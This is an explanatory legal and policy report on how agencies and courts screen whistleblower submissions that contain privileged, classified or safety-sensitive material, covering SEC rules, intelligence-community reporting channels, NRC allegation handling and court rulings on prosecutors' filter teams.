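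Strauss and Grundfest find support in the Senate debate, where Senator Mike Enzi, a key supporter of the bill, said that lawyers would report inside the corporation and "not to an outside party, such as the SEC". The ABA warned later that month that the bill could let the SEC override attorney-client privilege, but they see no sign that Congress intended this. Part 205 also doesn't force lawyers to break state rules. Reporting to the SEC is optional, so a lawyer in a state with stricter confidentiality rules can obey both sets of rules by not reporting.

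Other scholars think "minimum standards" is a broad enough instruction. They also cite *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), in which the Supreme Court considered a federal rule that let non-lawyers practise before the Patent Office despite Florida's objections. Strauss and Grundfest answer that in *Sperry* the statute itself authorised the practice. Their textual argument is stronger, but courts have had few chances to test it, because the SEC keeps its sources confidential and a company rarely learns that its lawyer has reported it.

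Strauss and Grundfest also accuse the SEC of inconsistency, asking why it spends time and money on filter teams if Part 205 overrides state rules. The SEC could say that some lawyers' tips fall outside Part 205, but they think this unlikely because its permissions are so broad. It could also say that lawyers accidentally include unrelated privileged documents when they send large batches. Strauss and Grundfest accept that this happens but would rather tell whistleblowers not to send privileged material at all. They think the SEC is probably being cautious, since filter teams protect its cases if a court rejects its view of Part 205.

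A stronger reply for the SEC is that Part 205 covers only lawyers who act for issuers. The engineer is not a lawyer, and if her company had no publicly registered securities, its lawyers would generally fall outside Part 205 too. The SEC would need a filter team for her memo even if it were right about state law, so its use of filter teams is weak evidence that it doubts its own position.

The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Strauss and Grundfest could not find out who serves on the filter teams, how closely they work with investigators, or whether they look for anything besides attorney-client privilege. The SEC appears to rotate enforcement attorneys through the work, whereas the Justice Department has set up a specialised unit. Strauss and Grundfest wanted the Manual to explain when the SEC uses filter teams, how it staffs them, and how a company can challenge their decisions.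 The 2026 revision added no such explanation to the sections on tips, accidental production or production without review.

### What it would cost to refuse privileged tips

Strauss and Grundfest make four recommendations:

- **Withdraw the claim to override state rules.** The SEC could delete the sentence that makes Part 205 prevail and allow lawyers to report only as far as state law permits. If it refuses, it should at least stop paying for information that lawyers disclose in breach of those rules.
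- **Match the Justice Department's standards.** The SEC should have a specialised filter team and publish its procedures.
- **Warn whistleblowers.** The SEC should announce prominently that it does not accept privileged information or reward people for breaching privilege.
- **Look harder for disguised material.** A lawyer on an internal investigation can pass on what she learned through a third party, and the tip may look as if it came from any employee. Filter teams should put more effort into detecting this.

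Strauss and Grundfest concede that these changes could reduce the number of reports from lawyers, who often have excellent information about violations. The loss could be greatest in California and New York, which have many public companies and confidentiality rules that conflict with Part 205. Linda Thomsen, then the SEC's head of enforcement, made a general objection to privileges in 2007, saying that they interfere with finding facts and need some offsetting benefit to justify them. Strauss and Grundfest reply that the SEC cannot give itself a power just because it would be useful, and should ask Congress for it.

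Their proposed warning could also discourage people who are not lawyers. If the SEC told the engineer to send nothing privileged, she might leave out the table of test results because a colleague had emailed it to the company's lawyer. Emailing it to a lawyer does not make the results privileged, but she has no reason to know this. A better warning would ask her for test records and her own account of events, and tell her to list any legal documents by date and author without attaching them or describing the advice. Some people would attach them anyway, so the receiving body would still need a filter team.

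### The search-term protocol in SEC v. Lek Securities

In *SEC v. Lek Securities*, a case against a New York brokerage, a federal court gave a rare public description of an SEC filter team at work. Strauss and Grundfest quote the 2018 opinion. The team searched the files for a set of terms and segregated potentially privileged documents. Each document stayed segregated until the defendant agreed that it was not privileged or the court ruled on the dispute.

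The method is quick, and it lets the privilege holder object before the case team sees a disputed document. Suppose a regulator searched the engineer's 400 files for the names of the company's lawyers, and 60 files matched. The case team could have the other 340 almost at once, but these might include the notes of her interview with the company's lawyers if she had written "legal" instead of a name, while the table of test results might be held back because of the email to the lawyer.

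Lek Securities knew about the review, so it could agree to release a document the search had caught by mistake. The engineer's company cannot do this because it does not know that the regulator has the table. Under the same protocol, the table would stay segregated until a judge ruled on it, unless the regulator also let a filter team lawyer read the matching files and release those that were plainly not legal advice.

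The transcripts about the nerve agent would probably contain no lawyer's name, so the search would leave them among the 340 files, and they would go to the case team with everything else.

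## Isolating classified or dangerous material on arrival

Agencies that handle classified information warn people not to send it by ordinary email or through a public website, and they offer separate channels for it. Some files still arrive through the wrong channel, and the agency must then contain them without losing the complaint. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, is the closest parallel to an AI regulator because it has to act on safety reports from private companies' workers while protecting details that could help an attacker.

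### Who may receive a classified complaint

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) lets employees and contractors of US intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside the government. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or retaliation for reporting an urgent concern, but not a disagreement about policy.

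Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) finds that a surveillance programme is collecting messages it has no authority to collect, and her evidence is a Top Secret report. Section 416 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, determines where she can take it. The website PolicyRisk reprints the current text. She may go to the inspector general of the Department of Defense or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG), who takes complaints from all the intelligence agencies. The NSA's inspector general can also accept her complaint, but must pass it to the Defense inspector general within seven days. An FBI employee may go to the Justice Department's inspector general.

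Since 2024 the complaint has had to be in writing. If the analyst cannot write it herself, the inspector general must write down what she says. A written account of a Top Secret programme is itself Top Secret, so whoever writes it must use approved equipment and store it in an approved place.

Hotlines try to keep classified documents off their public channels. On the IC IG's *IC Whistleblower Protection Act Disclosure Form* (2024), the whistleblower must affirm that neither the form nor its attachments contain classified information. If they might, the whistleblower should phone the hotline, on its open or secure line, and ask how to submit them. Anyone who ticks the box for a serious problem in an intelligence activity sees the word "STOP" and the same instruction to call. In practice, people can complete the form without calling only if they are reporting false statements to Congress or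 retaliation. The IC IG's public hotline page lists only open email, phone and fax.

How a classified complaint should reach the Defense inspector general depends on its level of secrecy. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Classified Complaints*, a Secret complaint should preferably go through SIPRNet, the government's network for Secret information. The DoD Inspector General's *About the ICWPA* also allows Secret documents to travel by registered mail or courier if the sender follows the department's security and marking rules. The analyst's Top Secret report can go through JWICS, a more restricted network, or by courier, but never by post. She can call an unsecured line to arrange delivery or a secure conversation, but on that first call she should give only the classification level and a way to reach her.

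These channels suit someone who still works at the agency. Section 416 also covers former employees, but an analyst who has left the NSA can no longer log in to JWICS. She would have to phone and arrange to submit her report in person or by another approved method.

The investigators who receive the material must have both a clearance and a need to know. Some programmes restrict access further, to a short list of cleared people, so the hotline may have nobody on staff who can read a complaint about such a programme. It must then find a reader through someone with access, without alerting the managers accused in the complaint.

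If the inspector general finds the complaint credible, it goes to the agency head and then to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or does not transmit it accurately, the analyst may contact the committees herself. She must first give the agency head a statement of the complaint through the inspector general, then obtain and follow instructions for contacting the committees securely. The head of the agency she is complaining about can therefore delay her by not issuing the instructions, an issue that also arose in the 2025–26 complaint about Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard.

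Section 416 gives her one way to alert Congress sooner. She may tell any member of either committee, or its staff, that she has filed a complaint with a particular inspector general and when she filed it. The message need not include classified information, and the committee can then ask what happened to the complaint.

### The Office of Special Counsel's separate route

The Office of Special Counsel is an independent agency that takes reports of wrongdoing from federal employees. Section 1213 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Provisions relating to disclosures of violations of law, gross mismanagement, and certain other matters*, governs those reports. If a law specifically prohibits a disclosure, or an executive order requires secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs, the section covers the disclosure only if the employee makes it to the Special Counsel, an inspector general or another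 official designated by the agency head. It does not cover an employee who gives the same information to a journalist.

Subsection (j) has a further rule for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Suppose a customs official finds an intelligence report showing that her department ignored a warning about a smuggling route, and she reports it to the Special Counsel. If a law or executive order prohibits disclosing the intelligence report, the Special Counsel sends the matter to the President's National Security Advisor and the two congressional intelligence committees. That referral ends the Special Counsel's involvement, as the Office of Special Counsel explains in *When a Disclosure Involves Counterintelligence or Foreign Intelligence Information*.

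A referral under subsection (j) sends the official's report to people who can lawfully handle it, but the Special Counsel no longer follows it up. In an ordinary case, the Special Counsel can require the department to investigate and report its findings. After a referral, any follow-up depends on the recipients. One of them works for the President, so if the complaint concerned the White House, only the committees would be independent of the people accused.

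A classified file is transferred only if it contains foreign intelligence or counterintelligence information. A secret file about a faulty weapon might contain neither and would then stay with the Special Counsel. Someone in that office therefore needs a clearance to read enough of each file to see which rule applies.

### When classified data reaches the wrong system

Suppose the NSA analyst misses the warning and attaches her Top Secret report to an ordinary email to a hotline. Security staff call this a spill, meaning that classified data has reached a system nobody approved for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers spills in control IR-9 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. The text in SPARTA's *IR-9*, a page in the Aerospace Corporation's security database, requires an organisation to:

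- assign people to respond;
- identify the information involved;
- alert them through a channel that had no part in the spill;
- isolate the contaminated system;
- eradicate the information from it;
- look for other systems that the information may have reached.

The organisation then adds any further actions of its own.

If an attachment is classified, the intake officer who opens it will probably see a marking at the top of the first page. She should then stop reading and write down the file name, the marking and the time. A classified file with no marking is harder to catch because recognising it may take someone who knows the programme.

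The recipient should notify the security officer by phone or in person, and should not forward the email. Forwarding creates another copy and another reader. NIST's discussion of the control, in the version on Open Security Architecture, gives the same reason for using a separate channel.

Security staff disconnect the mailbox and the officer's computer. How much they isolate depends on the classification level, the type of storage, the system's security and the clearances of its users. A mailbox is a smaller problem if all its readers have Top Secret clearances than if an uncleared contractor manages it.

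Staff check for copies in backups, on phones that download the same mail, and in any case database that saves attachments automatically. The hotline can't delete the copies in the analyst's outbox or on her email provider's servers.

Erasing the attachment can destroy both the evidence and the complaint, so someone with the right clearance should first move the email and the report to an approved system and record how they arrived. Staff should also save the mail logs before they erase anything. IR-9 lists eradication before the search for other contaminated systems, so a team that followed that order rigidly could delete the records showing where the report went.

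IR-9 has no separate step for assessing harm, so the agency has to include it among its own further actions. The agency should find out who opened the report, whether anyone outside the government could have read it, and whether the NSA needs to change the programme as a result.

IR-9 leaves each organisation to decide who does what. At Tarleton State University, a public university in Texas, *IR-9* assigns these roles for spills of confidential information, which is much less sensitive than classified data. The people responsible for an information system identify what has spilled and alert the chief information security officer, who then works with a security team to isolate and clean the systems.

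It makes sense for people who know the information to identify the sensitive material and for specialists to remove it, but in a whistleblower case, the people who know it best may be the ones the whistleblower has accused. If hotline staff ask a surveillance programme's manager whether a report about the programme is classified, they reveal that someone reported it. An inspector general therefore needs a classification expert from outside the programme, and the security team's incident log should identify the sender by a case number.

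Cleaning can also take a long time and lock staff out of their systems. An additional NIST control, which ATO Pathways reproduces, requires procedures that let affected staff keep working. A hotline needs a second mailbox and phone line ready, or one misdirected attachment could stop it from receiving other reports.

### A nuclear worker's report with protected security information

Most details of a nuclear plant's security are not classified, but federal rules restrict some of them as safeguards information. For example, a guard who tells the NRC that an alarm on an outer door has failed might want to send the patrol schedule to prove that nobody checks the door for hours. An engineer's AI test transcripts could need similar handling even though no government has classified them.

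Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the directive for handling such reports, any employee may receive the guard's allegation, however minor it is. The employee should remind him of the rules for sending protected information. If they are speaking somewhere unsuitable, such as the plant's canteen, the NRC makes separate arrangements. The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), which has more detailed instructions for staff, lists encrypted email, double-wrapped post and secure phone lines as examples.

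The employee informs her supervisor and the office's allegation coordinator, who manages the file. Together they check for an "overriding safety issue", which would require an immediate response. The employee should forward a written record within five days and keep no copies once the coordinator has received it.

The coordinator stores the file in a designated place and gives access only to staff who need it for their work. The 2016 manual also requires staff to keep safeguards information in an approved container, separate from other allegation files. The 2024 directive refers staff to the agency's security directive for those storage rules. File names contain a number and never the guard's name. Staff may not put allegation documents in ADAMS, the NRC's public records system.

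Details that are harmless separately can together become safeguards information, a problem the Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses in its security directive. A guard's email about an alarm might reveal little, and so might a site map, but combined with a patrol schedule they would show an intruder when and where to enter. Someone therefore has to review the whole submission before staff divide it among readers.

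A review board normally meets within 30 days to decide how serious the allegation is and what to do about it. A senior manager chairs the board, which also includes the coordinator and at least one other responsible member of staff. The board arranges for security specialists to discuss how to categorise a security concern. It can order an inspection or technical review, or ask the company for information.

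Staff generally don't test an allegation or discuss it with the company before the board meets. But if the failed alarm is an overriding safety issue, managers can contact the company at once and have the board review the decision afterwards. Under the 2016 manual, staff also don't have to delay a repair to let the guard respond, or wait for him to agree that his report contains safeguards information.

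An inspector may not need the guard's file, because she can go to the door and test the alarm. The NRC tells inspectors to write up such problems without revealing that anyone made an allegation. The company learns about the fault, the patrol schedule stays in its container, and the guard has some protection because a routine inspection could have found the same fault.

The NRC has had more difficulty telling whistleblowers what it did. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it restricted the security details it would release, even to the people who had reported the problems. Some of them went public in 2005 and 2006 because they were dissatisfied with its limited replies. In 2007 the agency adopted guidance that let staff respond more fully. It revised the guidance again after reviewing how it had handled reports in 2007 about inattentive guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The changes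 included new instructions on contacting whistleblowers and checking companies' answers.

### Who decides, how quickly, and whether the complaint waits

| Route | Who decides that the material is sensitive | Time limit | Does the complaint wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence inspectors general | The whistleblower before sending, then government classification reviewers | 14 days to judge credibility, then 7 days for the agency head to forward it | The time limits have no pause for classification review, but a dispute can still delay it |
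| Office of Special Counsel, subsection (j) | The Special Counsel's office | None | The Special Counsel stops work on it after the transfer |
| Spill response under IR-9 | Whoever the organisation assigns | None | Possibly, unless staff first move it to an approved system |
| NRC allegation programme | NRC staff with security expertise | Review board normally within 30 days | Urgent safety action does not have to wait |

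The intelligence route relies most on the whistleblower's own judgement. She has to decide whether her account is classified before she sends it, although she may not know that a date or code name is secret. The IC IG later reviews every form and attachment for classification, but by then the secret may already be on an unclassified system.

*Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, counts the 14-day limit from the day the inspector general receives the complaint. But under the current wording of section 416, the period begins when the employee confirms that she intends to report to Congress, which can be later. If the analyst took her complaint to the NSA's inspector general and confirmed her intention as soon as the Defense inspector general received it, the complaint could take up to 28 days to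 reach the committees. It could take longer if nobody told her that she had to confirm.

In 2019, a dispute over whether a complaint counted as an urgent concern delayed its transfer to Congress. An intelligence employee had complained about what the President said on a telephone call with a foreign leader. The Intelligence Community Inspector General considered the complaint an urgent concern, which would have required the Director of National Intelligence to forward it within seven days. In *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the Justice Department (2019) concluded that the call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority, so he did not have to forward the complaint. It first issued this opinion in classified form on 3 September and signed an unclassified version three weeks later, so the public could not examine the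 legal argument for withholding the complaint during that time.

A 2022 law gave inspectors general sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. That should prevent a repeat of the 2019 dispute. But the law does not settle who may read the classified parts of a complaint or how to send them to Congress, and disagreements about either can still cause delay.

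The NRC's approach seems the best of these for a safety report because staff can deal with the danger before they decide how to classify every page. It works partly because the NRC already oversees the plant and can send an inspector. An office with no power to inspect would depend more on the whistleblower's documents and might have to finish screening them before it could act.

### What sending too much can cost the whistleblower

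In 2024 Congress added a protection to section 416 for people who disclose classified information to an intelligence agency's inspector general. If the analyst lacks the clearance for a report but follows the required security procedures when she hands it over, the law treats her disclosure as authorised, so it does not breach her nondisclosure agreement or the laws against unauthorised disclosure.

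An analyst's protection depends on how she sends the report. She should be covered if she delivers it through an approved channel, but she could lose the protection if she sends the same pages from a personal email account, because she has not followed the procedures. The protection also does not change the rules on removing, storing and keeping classified documents. If she takes the report home to copy it, she may therefore be punished for taking it, even if she later gives it to the right person. She could lose her clearance and her job, and in a serious case be prosecuted.

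The DoD Inspector General warns that the ICWPA, despite its title, does not protect intelligence employees from retaliation either, though other laws and a presidential directive do. The IC IG may also disclose the whistleblower's name without her consent if an investigation makes that unavoidable, or to the Justice Department official who decides whether to prosecute. The wording of the second exception would cover a case against her as well as one against the people she reported.

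The nuclear guard could lose his anonymity by sending too much. If he emails the patrol schedule from his home computer, the company may need to recover the copy, and it cannot do that without knowing who has it. The NRC allows staff to give the company his name when that is necessary to retrieve and control safeguards information. They must first confirm that the document is safeguards information, and they should tell him that they have released his name or are about to. If he had reported only the failed alarm and told the NRC where to find the schedule, there would have been no stray copy to recover.

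## Choosing who reviews: prosecutors' filter teams and the courts

Once a submission is in quarantine, someone has to open it. Government lawyers can start at once, but they work for the same government as the investigators. A judge is more independent but has less time. The company knows its own legal advice best, but it may be the subject of the report. US prosecutors have faced this choice for decades, mostly after searches, and the people they searched have often challenged their choice in court.

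### The Justice Department's procedure

Prosecutors used filter teams informally until 1995, when Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick issued a policy memo on searches of lawyers' offices. According to Dincher (2023), the teams are now common well beyond investigations of lawyers. The current rule is section 9-13.420 of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Manual*, in the chapter *Obtaining Evidence*. It applies mainly to searches of lawyers under suspicion, including in-house lawyers, and extends to their phones, email and cloud accounts.

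Suppose prosecutors suspect an in-house lawyer at the engineer's company of helping to conceal the nerve agent result and want to search his office. They must get senior approval and consult a specialist office in the Justice Department's Criminal Division, showing it the draft warrant and the filter team's instructions. Since the U.S. Department of Justice's *Clarification to JM 9-13.420* (2020), the Criminal Division must in turn consult the Deputy Attorney General's office.

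The filter team consists of agents and lawyers "not involved in the underlying investigation", which is the only qualification the rule sets. It does not require experience with privilege, and it does not forbid a filter team lawyer from reporting to the same supervisor as a case team lawyer.

Prosecutors should give the filter team its instructions and discuss them thoroughly before the search. Filter team lawyers may advise the agents during the search but should not take part in it. Afterwards, the filter team may not tell the case team anything until the lawyer in charge of the filter team approves.

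The rule does not specify who settles disputes. Before anyone approves the warrant, prosecutors should decide whether the reviewer will be a filter team, a judge or a special master (an outsider the court appoints for a particular task). They should also decide whether a judge or special master will see every document or only those the filter team thinks may be privileged. Sending only the doubtful documents saves time, but the judge or special master then never sees a privileged document that the team has wrongly cleared.

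The department states that these guidelines give nobody enforceable rights, and it keeps its sample instructions on an internal website. A lawyer who thinks prosecutors broke the guidelines must therefore persuade a court on other grounds, such as the privilege itself. That was usually difficult until 2019. Many courts had approved filter teams, according to an analysis published by Thomson Reuters, and prosecutors commonly described the team in their warrant application, so the judge approved it along with the search before the lawyer knew about either.

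### Borrowed prosecutors and full-time reviewers

A filter team often consists of people who normally do other work, such as a prosecutor who reads a suspect's legal files for a few weeks and then returns to her own cases. In 2020 the Criminal Division's Fraud Section set up a Special Matters Unit, whose lawyers specialise in privilege questions. The law firm BCLP links this move to complaints that filter teams are not disinterested and have made repeated errors.

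Full-time reviewers might judge documents differently from borrowed prosecutors. A borrowed prosecutor spends most of her career trying to obtain evidence, and a broad reading of privilege in this case could hurt her in the next one. A full-time reviewer's reputation depends on judges upholding her decisions. She also gets more practice, so she is more likely to notice that the engineer's notes from her interview with the company's lawyers may be privileged.

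A prosecutor temporarily assigned to a filter team may read about an unrelated offence and then return to an office that could prosecute it. This is less of a risk with full-time reviewers, who have no cases of their own to return to, although they still have colleagues who prosecute cases.

Specialists may develop their own bias towards withholding too much, because their managers will hear about a privileged document that leaks but probably not about an ordinary document that is withheld. Prosecutors in a fraud case would lose some evidence as a result, and in a safety case the table of test results could be kept from the people who need to act on it. A specialised unit should therefore report how many documents it withholds and how long its reviews take, as well as how many privileged documents leak.

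### Subpoenaed documents that prosecutors did not yet have

Each federal appeals court, or circuit, sets precedent for the federal courts in its region, and the circuits have treated filter teams differently. The Sixth Circuit limited their use in 2006. Larry Winget had owned Venture, a car parts supplier that filed for bankruptcy in 2003. Auditors working for its new managers concluded that Venture had overpaid his other companies by millions of dollars. A federal grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges, ordered Venture to produce documents. Venture waived its own privilege, but its offices still held papers that might contain legal advice to Winget or his other companies.

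The government proposed a filter team of at least one prosecutor from the same office as the case team and at least one postal inspector. The team would return clearly privileged documents, send doubtful ones to the judge, and give the rest to the investigators without showing them to Winget. Chief Judge Boggs (2006), in *In Re: Grand Jury Subpoenas*, objected that if the team mistook a privileged document for an ordinary one, the plan had no check, because Winget would not see the document and so could not contest the mistake.

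Winget wanted his own lawyers to review the documents first. If they claimed privilege for too much, the government could find the mistake in their privilege log. The government replied that he might discover what the grand jury was investigating and would have a reason to delay. The court took the risk of delay more seriously than the threat to secrecy, which it considered small because Winget would see only documents that mentioned his lawyers or other representatives.

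It therefore ordered a special master to search the documents for a list of names that Winget and his companies would supply. Documents containing none of the names would go to the grand jury at once. Winget's lawyers would review the rest and release the unprivileged ones as they went, and the trial judge could set deadlines and punish delay. Boggs thought it appropriate for Winget's side to pay the special master.

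The ruling depends on the documents still being in Venture's offices, which meant the government did not urgently need a filter team. Boggs accepted that after a search, when agents already have the documents, a filter team can keep privileged ones from the investigators. A regulator that has received the engineer's folder is in much the same position, so the ruling does not stop it from using a filter team. The regulator still needs a way to catch any privileged document that the team clears by mistake.

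### The Baltimore law firm's 52,000 emails

In 2019 the Fourth Circuit stopped a filter team that had already started reading material seized from a law firm. Federal agents suspected a Maryland lawyer of helping drug dealers launder money, and the lawyer's defence counsel, a partner at a Baltimore firm, of obstructing the investigation. Fifteen agents searched the firm for six hours and copied the partner's entire mailbox.

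The firm later searched the roughly 52,000 emails and found only 116 that were sent by or to the suspected client or contained the client's surname. The other 99.8 percent included privileged messages about other people, some of whom the same US Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting. The agents had refused to limit their copying by name. The government argued that search terms might miss relevant messages and would show the firm what it was looking for.

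The filter team included prosecutors, a paralegal, tax and drug agents, and computer specialists. Its prosecutors worked in a different branch of the US Attorney's office from the case team. They could send the case team any document the filter team considered unprivileged, without asking the firm or a judge. A magistrate judge, who handles warrants and other preliminary matters, had approved the arrangement five days before the search after hearing only from the government.

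Judge King (2019), in *In re: Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019*, found three errors in that approval. Judges must decide disputes over privilege, so the magistrate judge could not delegate them to prosecutors, let alone to agents and paralegals. She approved the team before anyone knew what the agents would take, and without hearing from the firm. She also gave no sign of having weighed the principles that protect lawyers' dealings with their clients.

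King also objected to a clause that let the team ask the firm's clients directly to waive their privilege. Ethics rules generally forbid a lawyer to contact another lawyer's client about the case. These rules are also relevant to a regulator that hopes to resolve a privilege problem by phoning one of the company's directors.

The Fourth Circuit ordered the magistrate judge to take over the review, return everything unrelated to the suspected client, and then check the rest for privilege. But by the time the government handed over the files, the filter team had reviewed and coded most of them. The court could still keep those documents from the case team, but it could not undo the filter team's exposure to them.

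The decision is narrower than its language suggests. Judge Rushing, who joined it, wrote separately to stress the "unique facts and circumstances" of the case. She pointed out that a district judge had revised the protocol after the firm complained, so that no document could reach the case team without the firm's consent or a court order. The majority did not say that the revised protocol took over a judge's role.

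Steptoe's *DOJ Taint Team Practice Affirmed But Protocols Questioned* describes two later district court decisions along the same lines. Both judges allowed filter teams, but neither would let a team send supposedly unprivileged documents to prosecutors before the privilege holder had reviewed them. It can be hard to get an appeals court to consider such an arrangement. In a later case, the Fourth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction over a man's appeal concerning a modified filter protocol, so it did not consider his objections.

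### Letting the privilege holder review first

The Eleventh Circuit's *In re: Sealed Search Warrant* (2021) concerned a search of the Optima companies' Miami offices in a money laundering and wire fraud investigation. Agents took internal servers and paper files, including three boxes from an in-house lawyer's office. Under the original instructions, the filter team was to set aside communications to or from lawyers and give everything else to the investigators.

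A magistrate judge thought this would miss too much. It could miss an email in which a manager passed on a lawyer's advice to a colleague, because no lawyer sent or received it, and it could miss some work product too. The risk was greater because the companies were already defending a civil suit in Delaware over similar transactions. If their legal papers reached the prosecutors, the government could learn how the companies planned to defend themselves.

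The magistrate judge changed the procedure:

1. The government copies the seized items and sends them to the companies in batches.
2. The companies have 45 days from receipt to release unprivileged items to the case team and send the filter team a log of the others.
3. The filter team may read any item on the log and challenge the claim of privilege.
4. If the two sides cannot agree, the court or a special master decides.
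5. The case team receives a disputed item only if the companies agree or they lose the dispute.

He also required the filter team to come from outside the investigating office in Cleveland and to have a different immediate supervisor from the case team. Both conditions go beyond section 9-13.420.

The companies still appealed, seeking to stop anyone in government from reading the logged documents without their agreement or a court order. The Eleventh Circuit refused their request because they had not shown that they were likely to succeed in arguing that government filter teams always violate a privilege holder's rights.

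LexBlog reads the Eleventh Circuit's decision in the Florida case as approving filter teams at least where the person searched has a chance to review the documents first. Later in 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia cited that decision in *In the Matter of the Search of Information Associated with Redacted* (2021) but still found a government filter protocol "insufficient under the circumstances". A regulator could not cite the Florida case as approval for a secret review that excludes the company.

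### The files of Comey's former lawyer

Even a careful first review protects only the people who take part in it. The government obtained files belonging to Daniel Richman, a law professor who had acted as a lawyer for former FBI director James Comey, under warrants in 2019 and 2020. It returned to the files in 2025 while pursuing Comey. According to Lawfare's account of a court hearing, a prosecutor said that Richman and his attorney had reviewed the material first and removed what they considered privileged. The judge asked whether Comey had also had that chance, and the prosecutor said he had not.

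Besides the filtered set, the government had kept complete copies of Richman's devices, and in 2025 it searched them again without a new warrant. emptywheel's *Colleen Kollar-Kotelly’s Baby-Splitting with Dan Richman’s Devices* (2025) lists this search among three violations that Richman alleged. The other two were that agents had seized data from outside the dates in the warrants, and that they had failed to separate the relevant files and seal or destroy the rest.

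In an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, a federal judge in Washington found in December 2025 that the government had shown "callous disregard" for Richman's constitutional rights and ordered it to return his property. According to Law360's *Richman v. United States of America*, the government could deposit one sealed copy with a court in Virginia in case it later obtained a warrant. The judge kept the case open to enforce her order, and Vandergriff (2026) reports in *Richman v. United States* that it was still pending in January 2026.

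One document may have several privilege holders, so asking only one of them may not be enough. If the outside lawyer's memo advised both the engineer's company and one of its directors personally, each might have a claim. The regulator also has to lock the original folder after making a filtered copy, so that investigators can't bypass the filter team by opening the original.

### The reporter's devices

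In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone and two laptops, among other things. They were investigating a government contractor they believed had leaked classified documents to her. She had more than 1,200 confidential sources, all federal employees, from over 120 agencies or subagencies. A filter team of government employees would therefore have had access to information about other government employees who spoke to her in confidence.

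The U.S. government (2026) defended its filter team plan as consistent with the Fourth Circuit's Baltimore ruling. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected the plan in May (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026) and upheld a magistrate judge's decision to review the devices himself. The court noted that as few as a handful of documents might be relevant to the leak, and more than a thousand were not. It concluded that only a judge's review would protect the reporter's rights while letting the government obtain what the warrant covered.

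The government had argued that a judge could not do the review because the contractor had disguised some classified material and a judge might not recognise a secret in an email that named no source. The court replied that the relevant documents concerned a specific subject and that both sides could help the magistrate judge find them. The magistrate judge had ordered the government to propose search terms, and the government could give him the sensitive terms without showing them to the newspaper.

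A regulator could use the same method to search for a project's code name without revealing it. But the decision helps whistleblowers only indirectly. The court relied on the constitutional protection of the press and on the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which restricts searches for journalists' materials in criminal investigations. Neither would normally apply to a folder that an engineer sends to a regulator.

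### Whether filter teams share the prosecution's interest

Boggs compared a government filter team to a fox guarding a henhouse. The team's members have an interest in protecting privilege, because a leak can damage the case, but also in the investigation's success. They may sincerely take a narrower view of privilege than the holder's lawyers. He cited the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, in which a filter team gave investigators tapes of attorney-client conversations.

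King was also concerned about the firm's other clients. Agents may generally seize evidence of a crime if they come across it lawfully and its significance is immediately apparent, and the government never promised not to use that rule on the Baltimore firm's emails. Even if it had, King doubted that the team's agents could easily keep quiet about another client's crime when their superiors might want to know.

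The government has defended filter teams on several grounds. Sabin, writing around 2007, pointed to lawyers' ethical duties and the department's internal oversight. In Winget's case, the government argued that its team would be cautious because a leak could force prosecutors to prove in court that their evidence did not come from privileged material. In Baltimore, it said that a filter team's review was no different from a judge's and that waiting for a judge would delay the investigation.

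These points are fairly persuasive about deliberate leaks, since a prosecutor could lose her case and her career over one. They are weaker on honest mistakes, because a reviewer who does not recognise a document as privileged will not know to be careful with it, whatever her ethical duties. For such documents, review by the privilege holder or a second reader is more useful than a promise of good faith.

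A regulator's filter team would have a similar conflict even if the regulator never prosecutes anyone. Its members would want their agency to find the danger, and they would feel pressure to clear documents quickly if people might be at risk. But the case for having a judge read everything is weaker when the submission is small and mostly relevant. Most of the Baltimore firm's emails had nothing to do with the suspect, while the engineer chose at least some of her files because they bore on her concern.

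### Five kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Independence | Speed | Cost | Expertise | Risk to the whistleblower's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | Low | Can start at once | Low, but takes staff from other work | Know the subject; may know little about privilege | Moderate, because colleagues may recognise the source |
| Dedicated unit | Moderate | Fast if it has enough staff | Permanent salaries | Strong on privilege; can add technical specialists | Low if few people have access |
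| Judge | High | Often slow | Court time | Strong on law; needs technical help | Low if the proceedings stay sealed |
| Special master | High | Fast for a name search, slower for full review | Professional fees | Depends on the appointment | Moderate, because the files go to an outsider |
| Holder first | None, but others can check its log | Depends on deadlines | Mostly the holder's | Knows its own lawyers and advice | High |

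These ratings are judgements based on the cases and on how each arrangement works, because courts have not directly compared the five. Podgor and Metcalf (2023) found an inconsistent approach in the prominent cases of the lawyers Michael Avenatti, Rudy Giuliani and Michael Cohen (*The Fox Guarding the Henhouse*). King recounts that the judge in Cohen's case held a hearing before the filter team had read anything and then appointed a special master.

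A judge has no stake in the result but may not get to the documents for months. Nearly four months after agents took Natanson's devices, the magistrate judge had not begun his review, partly because the government had challenged his decision to conduct it. The district judge in the Optima case worried that routinely reviewing lawfully seized documents would overburden the courts. An AI regulator that receives hundreds of reports a year could not send them all to a judge.

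A special master can bring expertise that a judge lacks. For the engineer's folder, a court could appoint a privilege lawyer and give her a chemist to assess the hazardous transcripts, but then more people would read them. Payment is also a problem. Boggs could charge Winget's side because it was taking part in the case, but a regulator cannot bill a company for reviewing documents that the company does not know the regulator has.

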